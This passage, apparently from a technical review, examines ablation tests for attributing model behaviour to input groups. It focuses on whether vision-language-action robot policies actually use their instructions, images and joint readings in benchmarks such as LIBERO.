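It isn't clear how often interactions matter in practice. Yan and colleagues compared ContextCite with removing one part at a time from fifteen-part documents. Hiding the two parts that ContextCite ranked highest lowered the answer's log-probability by 0.389 nats more per token than hiding two random parts. One-at-a-time removal achieved 0.368 with about half as many runs. Strong duplication may have been uncommon in these documents, or 32 random subsets may have been too few to detect it.

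### Where to draw the boundaries

Heart scans provide the clearest example of dividing an input too finely. In *Ablation-Corrected Evaluation of Attribution Maps in Echocardiographic Ejection-Fraction Models*, Han and Kim (2026) tested networks that estimate, from a 32-frame ultrasound clip, the share of its blood that the left ventricle pumps out with each beat. Experts had traced the ventricle in two frames of each clip, when it was fullest and when it was emptiest. Han and Kim replaced the ventricle's pixels with pixels from elsewhere in the scan. As a control, they did the same to another region of equal area.

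Replacing the ventricle in every frame changed the network's estimate twice as much as replacing the control region did, and six times as much in a second network, which suggests that both networks use the ventricle. Replacing the regions only in the two traced frames didn't reveal this. The first network's estimate changed by 1.73 percentage points on average for the ventricle and 1.82 for the control region, apparently because the network could still get the missing information from the other 30 frames.

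The two results are compatible because they test different claims. The two-frame test shows that the network doesn't need the ventricle in those frames, even though doctors use them to define the measurement. Only the whole-clip test checks whether the network uses the ventricle at all. Even in that test, neither replacing the ventricle nor replacing a region highlighted by an explanation method had a noticeable effect in 62% of cases for the first network. Han and Kim point out that the surrounding heart muscle could carry equivalent information, and that their replacement preserved the ventricle's position and brightness. These tests replaced raw pixels rather than embeddings, but the embeddings of neighbouring video frames are likely to duplicate one another too.

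The group's boundaries should therefore match the claim being tested. To test whether a robot uses its wrist camera, an experimenter should ablate all the patches from that camera at every time step in the network's input. Ablating one patch or one frame tests a much narrower claim. If the claim is about a fact in a document, the group should include every passage that states the fact.

Pieces of the input that depend on one another also belong in the same group. One of Cohen-Wang and colleagues' examples is a question about which artist worked with the band King Crimson and released a solo album in 2011. The four highest-scoring sentences identify the album, its release date, the musician Steven Wilson, and his work with the band. Some of them refer to Wilson or the album only as "he" or "it", so deleting one sentence can remove its facts and also make a neighbouring sentence unclear. Such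 links are more common when the text is split into single words. When the researchers split it this way, ContextCite predicted the effects of deletion less accurately, which they suggest may be because words depend on one another more strongly than sentences do.

Yan and colleagues group embeddings by divisions the input already has, with one group for each passage, image, or second of audio or video. This is a sensible default, but even one second can be too short. They attribute their small effects on video to neighbouring seconds having much the same content.

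Moving a boundary can change the scores of groups on both sides, even though the network stays the same. In the earlier example, passages B1 and B2 each contained half of an answer that passage A gave in full. If the experimenter treats B1 and B2 as one group, A and that group each have a Shapley value of 1/2. If the experimenter treats them as separate groups, A's value rises to 2/3, and the values of B1 and B2 total 1/3. A ranking of groups therefore means little unless the experimenter fixes the boundaries before seeing the results.

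Ablating every camera on a robot would show whether it needs vision, but not which camera it uses, and would disturb the network much more than ablating one. A good compromise is to ablate the cameras both together and one at a time. If ablating them all has a large effect but ablating any one has none, the robot can be said to use its cameras and to be able to substitute one for another. Ablating all the cameras might also have no effect if another kind of input provides the same information, just as an instruction can be unnecessary when the scene allows only one sensible task.

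## What have these tests shown about robots that see and read instructions?

A vision-language-action policy is a network that controls a robot. At each step it receives camera images, a written instruction and often the robot's joint readings, and outputs the next movements. Developers usually start from a model that already handles images and text, then train it further on recorded demonstrations. The inputs fall into a few natural groups, which suits ablation. Researchers have mostly used ablation to test whether these policies use the instruction at all.

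Many of the tests use LIBERO, a simulated benchmark in which a robot arm handles household objects. It has four suites of ten tasks, called Spatial, Object, Goal and Long. All ten Goal tasks share one scene, so only the instruction distinguishes them. In the other suites, the scene largely reveals the task. Good policies complete over 90% of the tasks, but Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) point out in *LIBERO-PRO* that the test tasks are the training tasks with the objects moved by barely visible amounts.

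### Emptying the instruction

In *LIBERO-Plus*, Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) changed seven aspects of the LIBERO tests, such as lighting, camera angle and the wording of the instruction. Rewording the instruction lowered success by an average of 25.3 percentage points across ten policies, less than any other change except new backgrounds. For OpenVLA-OFT, a policy with 7 billion parameters, the drop was only 15.6 points.

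The researchers gave OpenVLA-OFT an empty instruction to test whether it copes well with new phrasings or hardly uses its instructions. Its success on Object tasks barely changed, and they report a significant fall only on Long tasks. They conclude that in practice the policy behaves much like one with no language input.

In *When Vision Overrides Language*, Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026) ran the same test on OpenVLA-OFT and on two policies from Physical Intelligence, π0 and π0.5. The last two rows of the table come from a retraining experiment in *LangForce* (Lian, Yu and colleagues, 2026), which trained one network on instructions and images and another on images alone. All figures are success rates.

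| Policy | Instruction | Spatial | Object | Goal | Long |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | Normal | 97.6% | 98.4% | 97.9% | 94.5% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | Empty | 83.2% | 98.2% | 10.0% | 85.0% |
| π0 | Normal | 96.8% | 98.8% | 95.8% | 85.2% |
| π0 | Empty | 28.0% | 26.8% | 3.4% | 15.6% |
| π0.5 | Normal | 98.8% | 98.2% | 98.0% | 92.4% |
| π0.5 | Empty | 68.2% | 56.6% | 10.2% | 71.6% |
| LangForce baseline | In training and test | 97.8% | 98.8% | 97.4% | 92.0% |
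| LangForce, vision only | In neither | 90.2% | 99.6% | 9.8% | 86.0% |

The Goal column is the easiest to interpret. A policy that attempts one of the ten tasks without knowing which one the user wants should be right about 10% of the time, and three of the four policies scored almost exactly that when given empty text instead of instructions. If the empty text had badly disrupted them, they would probably have scored near zero, so they seem to have kept working and lost little except the information about which task to do.

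These results are hard to reconcile with Fei and colleagues' report of a significant fall only on Long tasks. In *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026) also found that OpenVLA-OFT fell to 12.0% on Goal tasks. The teams may have used different versions of the policy or emptied the instruction differently. Such details can matter a lot. For π0.5 on Object tasks with an empty instruction, Fang and colleagues measured 56.6%, while Grant and colleagues measured 31.6% in one set of runs and 22.0% in another.

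The Object column is harder to interpret. The network trained without instructions reached 99.6%, so the scene contains nearly everything the tasks require. Yet with empty instructions, π0 fell to 26.8%, and Grant and colleagues found that SmolVLA, a policy with 450 million parameters, fell from 89.2% to no successes in 500 attempts. These policies may depend on instructions they could have learned to do without, or the empty text may disrupt them. SmolVLA also failed when the prompt was a single token or irrelevant text, so its failure isn't specific to empty text.

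Lian and colleagues offer a reason why training might produce policies that don't use instructions. Once we know the scene, there is a limit to how much information the instruction and the action can share:

I(instruction; action | scene) ≤ H(instruction | scene)

The right-hand side is the uncertainty about the instruction that remains once the scene is known. With ten equally likely tasks in one scene, it is ln 10, or 2.3 nats. With one task per scene it is 0, and a network can fit the training data without using the instruction.

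They go too far in saying this prevents a network from learning any dependence on the instruction beyond what the scene already provides. The data doesn't determine which input the network relies on, just as it didn't for the two sensors whose readings always matched. SmolVLA failed on Object tasks without its instruction, even though the scene was enough, perhaps because other tasks in its training had required the instruction.

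In their other retraining experiments, the need for instructions varied widely between tests. On 24 tabletop tasks from the RoboCasa benchmark, the network trained without instructions completed 44.6%, compared with 47.8% for the one trained with them. But when they trained on recordings of real robots and tested in simulated scenes that looked different, the version without instructions scored close to 0%, while the standard version scored 55.2%.

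### Naming a different target

Testing with an empty instruction can't distinguish a policy that never uses the instruction from one that follows it when there is one and otherwise does the usual task for the scene. Both succeed on this test because the scene is enough to indicate the task. They behave differently only when the instruction and the scene indicate different tasks.

Fei and colleagues created this conflict by replacing "pick up the alphabet soup" with "pick up the tomato sauce" in a scene that contained both, and changing the criterion for success to match. Success fell almost to zero. The robot might have understood the new request but been unable to carry it out. Recordings ruled out that explanation in the cases the team examined, because the robot still tended to go for the original object. This is much stronger evidence that the policy was not following its instructions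 than the result with the empty instruction.

Fang and colleagues turned this into a benchmark of 50 tasks. They recorded whether the robot completed the new task or the original one, and which target its gripper touched.

| Policy | Completed new task | Completed original task | Touched new target | Touched original target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 0.4% | 78.6% | 4.7% | 83.6% |
| π0 | 9.6% | 45.0% | 28.8% | 63.0% |
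| π0.5 | 13.2% | 60.9% | 30.8% | 65.6% |

OpenVLA-OFT almost always did what the scene suggested. The other two responded more to the instruction, as we might expect from their larger losses with an empty instruction. When the new target was a background object from the original scene, π0 touched it in 70.9% of attempts and touched the original target in 37.1%. (These add up to more than 100% because the gripper can touch both.) The averages also include objects that were absent from the policies' final stage of training, so some failures may have happened because the policy didn't recognise the object.

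The researchers then removed the original target from the scenes with background objects and kept the new instructions. Averaged over the three policies, the share of attempts in which the gripper touched the new target rose from 39.0% to 64.4%, and the success rate rose from 20.0% to 40.0%. The new instructions had apparently been influencing the policies all along, but the sight of the familiar target often outweighed them. Part of the gain could also come from having fewer objects in the scene, since a robot that reaches for objects at random is then more likely to touch the right one.

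### Evidence that the wording still matters

Zhou and colleagues replaced an instruction to put the salad dressing in a basket with meaningless text ("fdsgfdsgsd" or "xxx"), and the arm made nearly the same movements as before. They take this as a sign that the instruction contributes little. But the demonstration is qualitative, and its result is ambiguous. Like an empty instruction, nonsense doesn't specify a different task, so even a policy that normally follows instructions could rely on the scene instead.

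Tests with negated instructions are also hard to interpret. When Grant and colleagues told π0.5 not to do a task, it did the task in 96.7% of 30 attempts, compared with 86.7% for the ordinary instruction. This shows that the policy doesn't follow the meaning of the sentence, but the words may still affect what it does, because a policy that responded only to the name of the object would behave the same way.

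GR00T N1.5, a policy from NVIDIA, completed 93% of Object tasks with the correct instruction, 70% with an empty one and 50% with one that named the wrong object. If the policy ignored its instructions, these figures would be about the same. Naming the wrong object lowered the success rate more than leaving the instruction empty, so the policy probably responds to the content of the instruction as well as to its presence.

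Experiments on internal activations support this. A simple classifier could identify the kind of prompt from late layers of every language-using policy tested, with over 99% accuracy. This shows that the information is present, but it is only weak evidence that the information affects behaviour. An editing experiment gives stronger evidence. When the instruction was left blank, editing the activations at its positions restored the choice of goal in four of five policies, while random edits and edits taken from the wrong task did not. In these four policies, the instruction can therefore affect the movement, even if the scene often determines the outcome.

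Wulff and Cangelosi (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, tested finer changes of wording in π0.5 and GR00T N1.7. They took 10,000 moments from recorded demonstrations of Long tasks and altered the instructions in five ways:

- a synonym for a noun or verb
- a more general word, such as "fruit" for "apple"
- a reversed direction, such as "right" for "left"
- a random object that was not in the scene
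- an empty instruction

The researchers ran each policy on the original and altered instructions, then swapped internal activity between the two runs, one layer at a time, and measured how much this changed the error in the predicted movement. Both policies reacted relatively little to rewording and to absent objects, but strongly to empty instructions and especially to reversed directions.

The difference between absent objects and reversed directions would make sense if the policies use the scene to settle whatever the instruction leaves open. When "the left plate" becomes "the right plate", the instruction describes something else the robot could do. If the instruction names an object that isn't there, the robot has no alternative to carry out, so a policy can continue with the usual task. A test that used only absent objects would have made both policies look much less sensitive to language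 than they are.

The finding about directions is better supported for GR00T N1.7 than for π0.5. Much of the evidence comes from attribution patching, which uses gradients to estimate the effect of exchanging activity without running every exchange. When Wulff and Cangelosi ran the exchanges on selected layers, the estimates correlated with the measured effects at 0.95 in GR00T N1.7 but only 0.09 in π0.5. For reversed directions in π0.5, the estimates had the wrong sign.

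They also calculate every error against the original demonstration, so a policy that correctly moved right because the altered instruction said "right" would show a higher error, just as a confused policy would. They acknowledge that the experiment shows that language influences the movement, but not that the policy interprets it correctly.

### What a black image proves

Fei and colleagues also replaced camera images with black frames. Success fell almost to zero when every camera was blacked out, but three policies that had a wrist camera still scored 43.6%, 43.0% and 67.3% when only the third-person camera was blacked out. The researchers conclude that policies rely strongly on vision and that the wrist camera provides important close-range information.

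The collapse proves that these policies can't do the tasks with black images, but it doesn't show how much of the failure comes from losing information and how much from the black frames themselves, which a robot trained in well-lit scenes has probably never received. The partial blackout shows that one black image doesn't always cause failure, though two may be far more disruptive than one. Replacing the images with real ones from other scenes would be a useful check.

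A different network might manage the tasks without images, so the collapse does not prove that they require sight either. *Let It Be Simple* (2026) reports that a small policy without images completed 96.0% of Object tasks, 85.4% of Goal tasks and 82.2% of Spatial tasks, but only 31.8% of Long tasks. This was probably a separately trained version, not the full policy with its images removed. Either way, a robot can do most of the shorter LIBERO tasks without images because the objects are nearly always where they were in training.

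A policy can also depend on its images without using them to locate the target. When Zhou and colleagues removed the salad dressing from the scene, the arm still reached for the place where the dressing usually stood and closed on nothing. When they moved objects far enough from their usual positions, the success of OpenVLA and π0 fell to zero. These policies may have used the image mainly to recognise a familiar scene and select which learned movement to repeat. A black frame would remove that cue, and performance would collapse just as it would for a policy that tracks every object.

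Other policies may work differently. Grant and colleagues trained π0.5 on a physical robot arm and moved an object 10 to 15 cm from its earlier position. Without intervention, the policy went to the new position. When they inserted internal activity recorded before the move, it went to the old position in all 50 attempts. In a related test, inserting activity recorded during one task made the arm perform that task instead of the requested one in 26 of 26 attempts in one direction and 18 of 26 in the other. Random activity of the same size did so in only 1 of 48 attempts, so disturbance alone can't explain the result.

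In *LA4VLA*, Lin, Du and colleagues (2026) compared a missing image with a misleading one. They trained a policy on short movements in a stated direction, such as lowering an object. Then, in 100 cases, they kept the instruction and joint readings fixed and changed only the images.

| Images | Moved in the instructed direction | Average cosine with the demonstrated movement |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 98% | 0.95 |
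| Removed | 63% | 0.16 |
| From the same scene, but not matched to the instruction | 66% | 0.37 |
| From a movement in the opposite direction | 35% | 0.03 |

Random movement would match the instructed direction 50% of the time. Without images, the policy matched it 63% of the time, which is only a little better (95% interval roughly 53% to 73%). Even that small advantage might come from the joint readings, since an arm that starts high up is more likely to need to move down. The policy therefore relied mostly on the images to choose a direction, although the instruction stated it.

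But 35% is also far above the rate we would expect if the images alone decided the direction. A policy that followed the images 98% of the time would move in the instructed direction in only about 2% of the conflicting cases. The instruction may still have had some influence, or the contradiction may have made the movements erratic. The near-zero average cosine fits either explanation.

### Joint readings

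Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *A Causality-aware Infer-diagnose-refine Framework for Test-time Modality Adaptation in VLA Models*, tested images and joint readings in the same way. At each step they replaced one or the other with zeros and measured how far the predicted action moved. They then calculated the share due to images:

image share = E_images / (E_images + E_joints)

E is the average length of the change in the action. For X-VLA, a policy with about 1 billion parameters, the image share was 29.6% on LIBERO, 50.4% on the CALVIN benchmark, and 93.4% on one of the SIMPLER tests, which use a simulated Google robot. On LIBERO, the three other policies tested depended more on images than on joint readings.

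Zhang and colleagues conclude that the importance of vision varies between environments and designs. That is plausible, but a joint reading of zero can be a real pose, whereas an all-zero image is never normal. If zero is close to one robot's usual joint readings and far from another's, the share of influence attributed to images will differ even if both policies rely equally on joint readings.

They did compare zeros with means and random noise, but only as ways to correct the robot's actions. With π0.5 on LIBERO, the corrected policy completed 97.50% of tasks using zeros, 96.45% using means and 96.50% using noise, against 96.25% without correction. They suggest that zeros remove the information more completely, but such small differences in success are weak evidence for that. The differences also don't show which substitute gives the best estimate of what the policy depends on.

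These zeros also replace the raw input, and overwriting the embeddings could have a different effect. *How Should Vision-Language-Action Models Use Proprioceptive State?* (2026) describes three ways that models take in joint readings. In π0.5, the readings become text tokens in the prompt, so a zero reading is still ordinary text, but zero vectors in place of those tokens would be unfamiliar to the model. Overwriting the whole prompt would remove the joint readings together with the instruction. In OpenVLA-OFT, a learned layer turns the readings into part of the language model's input sequence, and it may not turn a zero reading into a zero vector. GR00T N1 sends its embedding of the readings directly to the part that generates actions, so an experimenter could overwrite that embedding without affecting the language model.

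The behaviour measure matters as much as the substitute. In *Let It Be Simple*, removing the joint readings lowered success from 99.6% to 18.2% on Object tasks and from 85.2% to 2.0% on Long tasks. Yet on recorded demonstrations, the policy without them predicted the arm's path about as accurately as the full policy, with 0.93 to 1.03 times the error. In a recording, every step starts from a position that the demonstrator reached, so the policy's own mistakes can't build up. Measuring only the predicted movements would have made joint readings seem hardly to matter. The same problem could affect Wulff and Cangelosi's results, which also came from recordings.

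Removing joint readings can even help. *Do You Need Proprioceptive States in Visuomotor Policies?* (2025) trained policies for real robots without them, using two wide-angle wrist cameras and movements relative to the gripper's current position. Average success rose from 0% to 85% when the test changed the height, and from 6% to 64% when it changed the horizontal position. The paper's explanation is that policies with joint readings had memorised the paths in their training data. Memorising paths works well in LIBERO, where object positions barely change between training and testing, so a test there could make joint readings look essential even if relying on them would cause failures elsewhere.
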